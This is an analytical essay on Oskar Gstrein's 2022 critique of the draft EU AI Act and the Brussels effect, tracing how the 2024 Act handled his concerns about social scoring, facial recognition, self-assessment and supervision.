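# Oskar Gstrein on EU AI Regulation: The Brussels Effect and Human Dignity

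## The 2021 AI Act proposal, the Brussels effect and human dignity

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted a revised text in 2024. During the negotiations, the legal scholar Oskar J. Gstrein published an article on the draft, *European AI Regulation* (2022), which asked whether the EU had prioritised setting standards and gaining political influence over human dignity and human rights.

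Gstrein has a background in law and philosophy and works at Campus Fryslân, an interdisciplinary faculty of the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. His staff page there, *prof. dr. O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein*, lists him as chair of Data Governance and Digital Autonomy. He studies how general principles, including human rights, become specific rules for data and technology.

### How EU rules spread

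The "Brussels effect" is the EU's power to set rules for world markets without a treaty or other countries' agreement. Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School coined the term. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) set out the theory, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gave a shorter version. The effect arises because a foreign company must meet EU rules to sell in Europe and may then find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. Bradford thinks this happens only when five conditions are met.

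One condition for the Brussels effect is market size. A company will pay to adapt its product if losing European customers would cost it more. When the EU began to regulate the recycling of old cars, Japanese and Korean manufacturers adjusted because they sold many cars in Europe, while American manufacturers, who sold almost none there, barely noticed. The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write and enforce rules and, if necessary, shut a company out of the market. It needs the political will to set stringent standards, since a product that meets the strictest rule will usually satisfy the laxer ones. The rules must also apply to inelastic targets, meaning those that cannot move away. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the food safety rules are, but a high tax on financial trades could push the trading to another continent.

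Market size, capacity, strictness and inelastic targets explain why a foreign company obeys EU rules in Europe. To explain why it would also obey them elsewhere, Bradford adds non-divisibility, meaning that making separate versions for separate markets is impossible or more trouble than it is worth. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods. EU labour law does not spread this way, because a multinational can follow EU rules on working hours in its European offices and other rules elsewhere.

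AI developers may or may not find it practical to offer separate versions in different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, note that a developer who wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version may have to change a basic feature early on and then maintain two sets of software, which would favour a single version. But Bradford had already warned that such technical obstacles can disappear, because companies have a reason to invent ways of separating their markets.

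The Brussels effect is de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules abroad, and de jure when other countries write similar rules into law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because an exporter that has already paid to comply has reason to lobby its own government to impose the same costs on its domestic rivals. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a government may also adopt similar rules because it thinks the EU's law is a good model, or because the EU promotes its rules through international bodies and trade terms.

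### The GDPR as precedent

The standard example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then about to lead the Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI, as Siegmann and Anderljung recount. The hope had some basis, since 157 countries, Gstrein notes, had national data protection laws by 2022, most of them on the European pattern of general principles that cover all sectors and do not depend on a particular technology. He takes the figure from *Now 157 Countries* (2022), in which Greenleaf counted 145 countries at the start of 2021 and twelve more by mid-March 2022.

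The count is a less direct measure of the GDPR's influence than it looks, because countries had been copying European data protection law long before the GDPR began to apply in 2018. It also covers only legislation, so it doesn't show how many companies extended European privacy rules to customers elsewhere.

Gstrein had doubts about the GDPR as a precedent before he wrote on AI. In *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR* (2021), he and his Groningen colleague Andrej Zwitter asked whether the regulation's reach beyond Europe promotes European values or European power. The GDPR applies to organisations anywhere in the world if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The Commission can also declare another country's data protection "adequate", which lets personal data flow there freely. Japan and South Korea brought their laws closer to the GDPR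 to obtain that status.

The two authors call a strategy power-based if it relies on economic and political weight, and they count the Brussels effect as one. They call a strategy value-based if it starts from human dignity and seeks norms that all parties accept freely because they believe in them. They prefer the value-based strategy mainly because it should last longer. Economic weight can spread any rule, good or bad. The EU might change its priorities, or another power might meet Bradford's conditions and produce a "Beijing Effect" with quite different rules.

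Gstrein and Zwitter test this on two disputes. The first concerned the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links about them. France's data protection authority wanted Google to remove such links on every version of its search engine worldwide. In 2019 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, did not require this but left national authorities some discretion. The second concerned data transfers to the United States. In July 2020 the Court struck down the Privacy Shield, a transfer arrangement on which more than 5,300 companies relied, after examining American surveillance programmes. It cannot examine the intelligence services of EU member states in the same way, because the treaties leave national security to those states. Gstrein and Zwitter conclude that the GDPR's reach raises "wrong expectations about the universality and enforceability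 of individual rights". They would prefer the EU to enforce its law properly at home and build agreement abroad, for instance through Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which countries outside Europe can also join.

The argument is stronger on the legal reach of EU law than on the Brussels effect itself. Both disputes were about how far EU law binds foreign companies and governments, whereas Bradford's theory is about companies that go further than the law requires. Convention 108+, the preferred alternative, was also progressing slowly, with 30 signatures and 13 ratifications by September 2021. The two authors concede that the GDPR has improved data protection around the world, and that a strict choice between power and values is too simple for internet governance. Still, the 2022 question about AI is recognisably the same question of power or values, with dignity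 again counted among the values.

### What dignity means in EU law

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Union's bill of rights, begins: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." FRA's *Article 1*, a page of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, includes the official Explanations to the Charter, which are not law but guide its interpretation. They describe dignity as a right in itself and as the "real basis" of the other rights. Nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity, and the authorities must respect dignity even when they restrict another right. For example, police may intrude on a person's privacy during an investigation if the intrusion is proportionate, but they may not violate that person's dignity.

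The Charter does not define human dignity. The best-known test comes from Germany, whose constitution opens with almost the same sentence. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig, building on Kant, argued that dignity is violated when someone degrades a person to a mere object, a means to an end or a replaceable quantity. Lawyers apply this idea to automated decisions, where software may sort people by score without anyone hearing their side. Article 22 of the GDPR partly addresses this worry by limiting decisions made by automated means alone.

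Dignity can also prevail over the single market. Neagoe (2025), in *Human Dignity as a Principle of Interpretation of European Union Law*, lists the forms it takes in EU law, including a general principle of law in the Omega case. In that 2004 judgment, the Court of Justice allowed the Bonn authorities to ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill one another, even though the ban restricted the freedom to provide services across borders. EU judges have long had to reconcile market law with rights, so "Brussels effect versus human dignity" need not mean a choice between the two. A law about the market can protect dignity, depending on its content.

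### From expert group to draft law

In March 2018 the Commission began to set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with members from different parts of society. The group is best known for its ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. The guidelines were not binding, and there was a dispute over how firm the group's advice should be. Members reported that industry pressure had led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its policy recommendations, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Von der Leyen promised legislation in 2019, and the Commission published a policy paper in February 2020. The draft followed fourteen months later, with 85 articles and nine annexes.

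The draft sorts uses of AI by risk. Commentators usually describe four levels:

| Risk level | Examples in the draft | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable groups that causes physical or psychological harm; social scoring by public authorities; live facial recognition by police in public places | Ban, with exceptions for police |
| High | AI in regulated products such as medical devices; AI in eight listed areas, including hiring, education, policing, border control and the courts | Detailed requirements and a check before sale |
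| Limited | Chatbots | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

Most of the text concerns the high-risk level, although Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that this level would cover only 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

The draft rests on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws to make the single market work. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* cites this article first and calls the proper functioning of the internal market its "primary objective". Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission feared a patchwork of national laws. Article 16, on the protection of personal data, is central to the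 GDPR but plays a much smaller part in the draft, chiefly as the basis for the limits on live biometric identification by police. Gstrein writes that the emphasis on the market surprised many observers, who had expected something closer to the GDPR's focus on rights.

The legal basis is weak evidence of the Commission's priorities, though. The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power, and the Charter adds no new powers. Article 16 covers only personal data, so a general law on AI had to rest mostly on Article 114, whatever the Commission thought about dignity. The draft's explanatory memorandum is better evidence. Bradford had described the EU's global influence as largely an accidental by-product of building its own market, but in the 2021 memorandum the Commission openly counted the ability to "shape global rules and standards" among the advantages of acting at EU level.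 The memorandum also lists four specific objectives, two on safety and fundamental rights and two on investment and the single market.

### The New Legislative Framework, step by step

For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the draft uses the method of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's product-safety system for goods like toys, lifts and machinery. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the wording to a 2008 decision that set a common template for product-safety laws.

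The law sets out in general terms what the company must achieve. The company needs a process for managing risks, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, clear information for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. European standards bodies then write technical standards, at the Commission's request, that fill in the detail. The company does not have to follow these standards, but it has a strong reason to, because the authorities presume that software that follows them meets the requirements they cover.

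The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For hiring software, the provider checks its own system and records the result. For biometric identification, an independent "notified body" must do the assessment unless the provider has fully applied the official standards. Where AI is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, the AI requirements become part of the existing check. After the assessment, the provider of the hiring software signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and enters the system in an EU database. It can then sell the software in every member state, and it has to repeat the assessment only if it changes the system substantially.

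From then on, national market surveillance authorities are responsible for catching systems that break the rules. Under the draft, they could fine a company up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for using a banned system or breaching the rules on training data, and up to €20 million or 4% for most other violations.

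## What Gstrein argued in 2022

Gstrein begins his article by noting that the draft surprised people who had expected a rights-based law like the GDPR. He infers the Commission's priorities from the draft's first article, which lists harmonised rules first and mentions bans only for "certain artificial intelligence practices". He sees two motives. The EU considers itself the frontrunner in digital regulation and wants to protect its citizens through such regulation. It also depends on others for new technology and hopes that legal certainty will attract investment.

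To find out whether influence took priority over dignity and human rights, Gstrein mostly looks for places in the draft where the protection is weaker than it first appears.

### Gaps in the bans

The draft bans manipulating people by distorting their behaviour with subliminal techniques or by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both bans apply only where physical or psychological harm is likely. Gstrein finds the wording too general to tell what the Commission was aiming at. The Court of Justice might have to work out the meaning case by case, which would take years.

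Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, whose critique Gstrein relies on elsewhere, had nearly the opposite complaint, that the bans were too narrow to matter. The Commission's examples were an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel too long and a talking doll that draws a child into dangerous games. In practice, harm from manipulation often builds up slowly, without a single event serious enough to prove. The draft also required intent, which few vendors would admit to. EU consumer law already prohibited many practices that distort consumers' choices.

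The narrowness is probably the worse fault, because judges can clarify a vague phrase but could hardly ignore an explicit requirement of harm. Gstrein's complaint is also a little unfair, because the phrase he criticises, "exploiting vulnerabilities of a specific group", leaves out the text's limit to age and disability.

His objection to the rules on facial recognition is stronger. The ban on live use by police has three exceptions: searching for victims of crime such as missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and looking for suspects in crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. But live facial recognition can find a missing child only if the equipment is already there. Gstrein therefore expects airports, metro stations and football stadiums to install it permanently. Without very strict oversight, someone could use it for other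 purposes.

Gstrein does not discuss the safeguards that the European Commission described in the draft's preamble. A member state would first have to pass a law permitting such searches. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use, although in an emergency the approval could come afterwards. The searches would also be limited in time and place. These safeguards weaken the objection but do not fully answer it, because they apply to the searches, and the cameras would stay up between searches.

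Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted the safeguards too. It was unclear whether one approval could cover every child on a missing persons list, and the draft did not explicitly require anyone to publish the number of approvals. The police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage, for instance to identify people after a protest. The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising people automatically in public spaces. So did European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, but its formal citizens' initiative failed to collect enough signatures.

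### From credit score to social score

The draft's ban on social scoring covers only public authorities and those acting for them. They may not score people's trustworthiness if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one in which the data was collected. Credit scoring remains legal, but the European Commission classed it as high-risk because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and because scoring can repeat old patterns of discrimination. Scoring systems that small providers build for their own use are exempt from this classification.

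Gstrein doubts that a ban on social scoring can work while credit scoring is allowed. He writes that many of the known social credit systems in China depend heavily on private credit scoring and gradually take in more data, until the score describes a citizen's general trustworthiness. He can imagine something similar in the EU if someone combined the growing amount of payment data with other profiling, such as how people use online government services. He doesn't go into more detail, but a hypothetical online lender shows how this could happen under the draft.

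Suppose the lender scores applicants on how they repaid earlier loans. This is a high-risk system, so the lender documents it, checks it against the requirements and puts it into use. A year later the lender adds data on what its customers buy. If the change is substantial, it must repeat the assessment, which it again carries out itself. Landlords and phone companies then start to buy the score, and people with low scores have trouble finding a flat. At no point does the ban on social scoring apply, because the lender is a private company and no public authority is involved.

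Finally, a city's welfare office buys the score to decide whose claims to investigate. The ban could apply only at this stage, but the office can argue that credit records and welfare payments belong to the same context because both are about money, a reading that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered possible. It can also say the score was only one factor in its decision, while the lender can blame the office for how it used the score. People are then living with something close to a social score, but it is hard to show that anyone has broken the ban.

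Other laws are also relevant, however. The GDPR limits decisions made by automated means alone, EU law forbids discrimination, and the high-risk rules would require the lender to examine its data for possible bias. The example is therefore good evidence that the ban is narrow, but weaker evidence that Europeans would have no protection against such a score.

Gstrein also tests only the Commission's original text. Almost a year before his article, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text for the member states' governments, had extended the ban to private actors. The ban would then have covered the landlords, although disputes about context would have remained.

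### Self-certification and supervision

Gstrein largely reports the view of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius that regulating high-risk systems with a method designed for lifts and toys puts too much trust in providers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, would probably write the technical standards, and since most companies would follow them, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that "the real rule-making" would happen in standard-setting. Consumer groups struggle to take part for lack of money, the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards, and each standard usually costs a few hundred euros to buy.

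The two organisations had no experience with fundamental rights. EU law also limits how far the Commission may hand rule-making to private bodies, a problem that is harder to overlook for a standard on fair hiring than for one on trampolines. Even the outside check on biometric identification might never take place, because standards would make it unnecessary and the Commission hoped to have them ready before the law applied.

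In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the European Commission justified its choice of self-assessment by arguing that AI was a very innovative sector in which expertise in auditing was only beginning to develop. It planned to combine providers' own checks with strong enforcement after sale. More than half of those who gave an opinion on enforcement in its public consultation had favoured this combination, and support was strongest among business associations.

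The plan therefore depends on supervisory authorities, in which Gstrein has little confidence. Each member state would name a national supervisory authority, which would work with sector-specific authorities. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would coordinate them. Gstrein asks how these arrangements would fit with existing supervision under the GDPR. This is difficult in credit scoring, for example, where financial supervisors would apply the AI rules to a bank's scoring system and the data protection authority would apply the GDPR.

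He also expects the GDPR's funding and coordination problems to return. Twenty-two data protection authorities reported in 2021 that their budgets were too small, and six of the 29 that supplied figures faced cuts. The French and Polish authorities disagreed over the size of a hotel chain's fine until a formal dispute procedure settled the matter in August 2022. The European Commission estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff for the AI rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this "dangerously optimistic", given that the larger data protection authorities employ hundreds of people. These numbers are the best evidence against the Commission's plan, since light checks before sale are defensible only if somebody checks closely afterwards.

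Gstrein misses one of their most important points. Unlike the GDPR, the draft gave people affected by an AI system no right to complain to the supervisory authority. It also gave them no right to sue the provider for breaking the AI rules. The tenant with the low credit score could complain to the data protection authority, but would have no right to complain to the AI authority. This omission is strange in an article about dignity, because the classic worry about automated decisions is that nobody hears the person's side.

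### Annexes and national security

The draft leaves key concepts to its annexes, including the list of techniques that count as AI and the list of high-risk uses, and lets the Commission amend them. Gstrein also warns that this could undermine democratic processes, though he grants that it makes policy more flexible and consistent. The danger is limited for the high-risk list, because the Commission could add uses only within the eight existing areas, and Parliament or the Council could veto its additions.

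Finally, Gstrein objects that the Act would not affect national security beyond law enforcement. Military AI would be left to the member states and to negotiations elsewhere, such as at the United Nations. He recognises that only a significant revision of the EU treaties could change this. Because the same limit would apply to any EU law on AI, it is not evidence that the Commission chose influence over dignity.

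### Gstrein's answers and forecasts

Gstrein concludes that it is "impossible to give a simple Yes or No answer" to his question. One reason is that the draft draws on many legal traditions, "potentially too many". It combines product standards, bans inspired by human rights, rules on risk, and incentives for innovation. The other is that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating while he wrote.

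Gstrein considers it "highly unlikely" that the AI Act will be flawless, and thinks it will probably not become as influential for AI as the GDPR has for data protection. Still, he expects it to be "a globally relevant point of departure" for designing and using AI for years to come. In his view, only the EU had the political and economic weight, the will and the ability to regulate AI comprehensively, as well as a constitutional system that clearly refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

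Gstrein wrote that it "would not be entirely surprising" if the negotiations were very advanced, or even finished, in the second half of 2023. He suggested that the Act's main achievement so far might be its pioneering role, because it had allowed society to seriously discuss regulating AI. He hoped that the final compromise would reduce most of the harm that AI systems, and the Act itself, could cause.

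### Does the argument hold?

Gstrein never defines human dignity. He mostly pairs it with human rights, and in his closing sentence with "broad societal welfare". This makes it hard to tell which of his objections are about dignity. If dignity means that nobody may reduce a person to a replaceable quantity, his objection to scoring people plainly is. Underfunded supervision affects dignity only indirectly, and the use of annexes is a question of democracy.

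A definition of dignity would also have helped Gstrein judge the European Commission's claims. The Commission invoked dignity to justify the bans and promised that the law would "enhance and promote" the rights in the Charter, listing dignity first. The rules on human oversight would have made a good test. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that data protection law usually connects human oversight with dignity, while the draft treats it as a way to reduce risks. An earlier, leaked version required that the people overseeing a system could disregard its output without fear of negative consequences. The published draft dropped this requirement and let each organisation arrange oversight at its own discretion, within the provider's instructions. That change bears more directly on Gstrein's question than most of the evidence he uses.

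He is also brief on the Brussels effect, listing Bradford's five conditions without applying them to AI one by one. His forecast that the Act would have less influence than the GDPR is therefore an informed guess. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Almada and Radu later applied the conditions one by one to a near-final text of the Act. They found the European market large enough and the EU's regulatory capacity sufficient. The rules were strict for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but light for most other AI, where another country could easily demand more. Companies could not avoid the rules by moving abroad, because the Act also applies when a system outside the EU produces output for use in the EU.

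The non-divisibility condition was only partly met. A company can keep selling a banned system outside Europe, and software made to order for a government is easy to keep separate. But many products are built on a few very large models, and maintaining two versions of these is expensive. Almada and Radu therefore expected a limited Brussels effect. This is compatible with Gstrein's forecast, and their analysis gives the reasoning he left out.

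Almada and Radu also give the best defence of the draft's design. Given the limits on the EU's powers, a product-safety law allowed the EU to use decades of experience and an existing network of authorities. In theory, such a law could even avoid the GDPR's enforcement problems. They call the Act "a reasoned response" to the EU's goals and constraints.

The defence explains why the draft looks like a product law, but it does not excuse all the draft's weaknesses. Product-safety law allows more outside checks than the Commission chose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the EU's timber regulation, also a product law, obliges authorities to accept substantiated concerns from civil society groups. A deeper problem is that product-safety law measures risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Almada and Radu think this fits a faulty machine much better than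 a loss of rights, which may be hard to measure or may build up from many small harms.

The GDPR is an awkward precedent for setting the Brussels Effect against human dignity, as the "versus" in Gstrein's title does. It was based on rights, and Gstrein himself reports that other countries copied it widely. Strict standards are also one of Bradford's conditions for the Brussels Effect, so stronger protection might have helped the AI Act to spread.

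The EU's pursuit of global influence may still conflict in practice with protecting dignity if it legislates in a hurry. EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, according to *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings. Gstrein warned of "hastily adopting an incapable legal framework". Harmonisation can also reduce protection directly. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the draft might stop member states from passing stricter rules, even for AI systems on which it placed no duties, and might force France to set aside some of its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms.

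Almada and Radu add that the Act's success abroad could itself do harm. If the Act protects rights poorly but still becomes the world's model, companies and the public may assume that a compliant system respects rights, and governments with little technical expertise may copy the Act's weaknesses. Almada and Radu saw signs of this in the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty, which Gstrein had listed among the parallel efforts outside the EU. In November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Union, and a draft of the Commission's instructions called for a treaty fully compatible with the AI Act. Such a treaty would be less able to make up for what the Act lacked. This is a better case for "versus" than Gstrein's, but it holds only if the Act does protect rights poorly.

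## Gstrein's concerns about rights and the law adopted in 2024

Gstrein last checked his online sources on 18 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By January 2023, an estimated 100 million people were using ChatGPT every month. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says its popularity surprised the EU's legislators. The draft AI Act sorted systems by intended use, which made little sense for a model with uses as different as writing poems and writing rejection letters.

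The member states' governments had agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared, according to European Sources Online. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, so it had time to react and included rules for the large models behind chatbots. Its text also put more emphasis on fundamental rights. For example, it would have required almost every organisation that used a high-risk system to assess the effects on people's rights first. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted during the final negotiations that autumn. Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

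Gstrein had guessed that the negotiations might finish in the second half of 2023, and they did, three weeks before the end of the year. He was a little lucky, because he had not foreseen the dispute over general-purpose models, and that autumn it seemed possible that the Act would fail. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, the governments approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

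In 2022 Gstrein inferred the Commission's priorities from the first article of its draft. By that test, the adopted law gives rights more prominence. Article 1, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), now begins with a statement of purpose that still puts the internal market first but also includes "a high level of protection" for health, safety and the Charter's fundamental rights. However, a purpose clause is weak evidence of a law's priorities, and most of Gstrein's objections concerned specific rules.

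### Social scoring and credit scoring

The ban on social scoring in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) now applies to everyone, which meets Gstrein's concern about who must obey it. Article 5 no longer mentions public authorities, and the legislators explain in *Recital 31*, part of the preamble, that scoring by "public or private actors" may violate the right to dignity. The kinds of bad treatment that trigger the ban are the same as in the draft.

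Gstrein's main worry was that credit scores could gradually turn into social scores. Credit scoring remains legal under the law adopted in 2024. It is still classified as high-risk, and small providers that build scoring systems for their own use have lost their exemption. The legislators added in Recital 31 that the ban on social scoring should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose.

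The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, address which data a lender may use. Ordinary credit scoring falls outside the ban if it relies on relevant financial circumstances, such as income and debts, and complies with consumer law. A credit agency breaks the ban if it uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan. So does a welfare agency that predicts benefit fraud from people's behaviour on social media. A lender that looks at what its customers buy falls between the permitted and prohibited cases. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

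The Court of Justice addressed another part of the problem in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the same week as the AI Act deal. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency gave only a general outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this argument, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency had officially decided nothing.

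The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The GDPR permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the agency relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand a human review, give their own view and contest the result.

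A tenant whom a landlord rejects because of a low credit score may benefit more from this than from the wider ban. The tenant can turn to the company that produced the score, although it may be hard to show how heavily the landlord relied on it. Gstrein's concern has therefore been partly addressed, largely through data protection law.

### Manipulation and facial recognition

The legislators also rewrote the bans on manipulation to cover deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people in a difficult social or economic situation. The bans now apply if a system has the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if the provider did not intend it, and the harm may be financial. These changes address much of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's complaint that the bans were too narrow.

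Gstrein had complained that the bans were too vague, and the final law largely leaves that problem unresolved. The harm must now be "significant", a term that also needs interpretation. When the Commission presented its guidelines, heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported that undefined terms were still causing uncertainty among operators. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur tells companies that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Gstrein had expected much the same, but he thought the Court would have to make the assessments.

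The rules on live facial recognition became considerably stricter. The three exceptions for police remain, but when police search for a suspect, the offence must now be one of sixteen listed, such as murder or armed robbery, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Before using a system, the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it. In an emergency they may still start without approval from a court or an independent authority, but they must now request it within 24 hours, and if they do not get it they must stop and delete the data.

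The police must also report each use to two national authorities, and the Commission publishes yearly figures, which the draft did not explicitly require. For recorded footage, the police need approval within 48 hours and may not search without a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules do not stop a city from permanently installing suitable cameras in its metro stations, because the ban covers the use of the technology and not the equipment. Gstrein had asked for very strict oversight if such infrastructure was put in place. The legislators provided much of this oversight, so his objection is partly met.

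### Who checks the system, and who can complain

The AI Act most clearly fails to address Gstrein's objection to self-assessment. Under Article 43, providers still check their own systems for most listed uses, and providers of biometric systems can still avoid an outside check. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, kept these provisions.

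Article 6 now lets providers conclude that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The system is then exempt from the high-risk requirements, but the provider must still document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

The most important new safeguard is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. The "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system, must carry it out. For example, a welfare office that wants to use software to check claims must describe how and how often it will use the software, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the software, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the supervisory authority. Private companies have the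 same duty if they provide public services, score people's credit or price life and health insurance.

In 2022 Gstrein mentioned several proposals for assessments of this kind and hoped they would lead to more inclusive ways of designing AI. Article 27 partly fulfils this hope. Parliament had wanted deployers to involve representatives of the people affected, but the adopted article does not require this. The authority does not have to approve the results, and private employers that use hiring software do not have to carry out an assessment. Article 2 at least allows member states to pass laws that protect workers better, which partly addresses the fear that the Act would block stricter national rules.

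Article 85 partly fills a gap that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed but Gstrein missed. Anyone who believes that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the violation did not affect them. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can take the authority to court if it does nothing. Parliament proposed a similar right to go to court for the Act, but negotiators dropped it.

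Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a human finalized. Gstrein had mentioned unexplained automated decisions only in passing, as one of several known problems, and Article 86 largely addresses this one on paper.

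The right to an explanation has a weak point in the case of the rejected tenant, because a landlord who merely buys a score could argue that the scoring company is the deployer. The right also doesn't include a hearing, so people still have to rely on the GDPR for the right to give their own view.

### The definition of AI and the supervisors

The law adopted in 2024 partly addresses Gstrein's objection to leaving key concepts to the annexes. The legislators dropped the annex listing AI techniques and defined AI in Article 3, in wording close to the OECD's. Gstrein and colleagues consider this easier to understand and more democratic, but less future-proof, because changing the definition now takes a full legislative procedure. The list of high-risk uses remains in an annex that the Commission can amend.

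Gstrein had wondered whether the Commission would still chair the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Under the 2024 law it does not, because the member states' representatives choose one of their own. But the Commission gained a more valuable power, which is to supervise general-purpose models through a new AI Office. Each member state may divide the remaining supervision among several authorities as long as it names a single point of contact. Data protection authorities will often supervise AI in policing and border control, but financial supervisors remain responsible for banks' credit scoring, so the overlap with the GDPR that worried Gstrein persists.

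Maximum fines fell for most violations, though stronger penalties might have made up for the law's complicated structure. The maximum for breaking the rules on training data fell from 6% to 3% of worldwide turnover, and for most other violations it fell from 4% to 3%. The maximum for using a banned system rose from 6% to 7%.

Gstrein's concern about supervision has mostly not been addressed, and the early record gives some support to his pessimism. In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that responsibility for enforcing them was "highly scattered" and that no authority had announced any action. This is weak evidence so far, since the authorities had only been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. Legislators later cited the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

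National security also remains outside the Act, as the treaties require. Under the adopted text, the exemption explicitly covers private companies working for the military or the intelligence services.

### A "hybrid regulation"

Gstrein wrote about the Act again in 2024 with his Groningen colleagues Noman Haleem and Andrej Zwitter. They call it a "hybrid regulation" because most of it concerns product safety, standards and consumer protection, while the bans belong to the law on discrimination, data protection and even criminal procedure. In 2022 Gstrein had feared that the draft combined too many legal traditions. The 2024 paper is less critical of the mixture and describes it as a compromise without which the Act might not have passed before the European elections.

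The paper is mainly about general-purpose models, for which the Act has a separate chapter. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. It must also give documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities, although open-source providers are largely exempt from this duty. Providers must do further testing on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission may also designate a model on other grounds. Gstrein and colleagues find the general criteria vague and the calculation threshold overly precise. They suspect that legislators at some point stopped thinking about technical details and simply gave the authorities a way to investigate the biggest models.

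Their doubts about enforcement come from how the GDPR was enforced. Critics accused the Irish data protection authority of being too cautious with the American technology companies whose European headquarters are in Ireland, which led to serious conflicts with other national authorities. Enforcement of the AI Act is similarly decentralised, except for the rules on general-purpose models, and in 2024 it was unclear whether the AI Office would find enough experts.

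Gstrein and his co-authors also doubt the AI Act's democratic legitimacy. Negotiators made major compromises under great time pressure, and officials will now decide what many of the rules mean. They compare this with the EU's phase-out of traditional light bulbs between 2009 and 2013, for which elected legislators had set broad guidelines and the Commission had worked out the details. There was a backlash when people realised that "the Commission" was taking away their bulbs. Parliament and the governments can revoke the powers that the Act delegates to the Commission, but they have no such control over the technical standards of CEN and CENELEC, which are probably the harder problem for the Act's legitimacy.

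### Can a product law protect rights?

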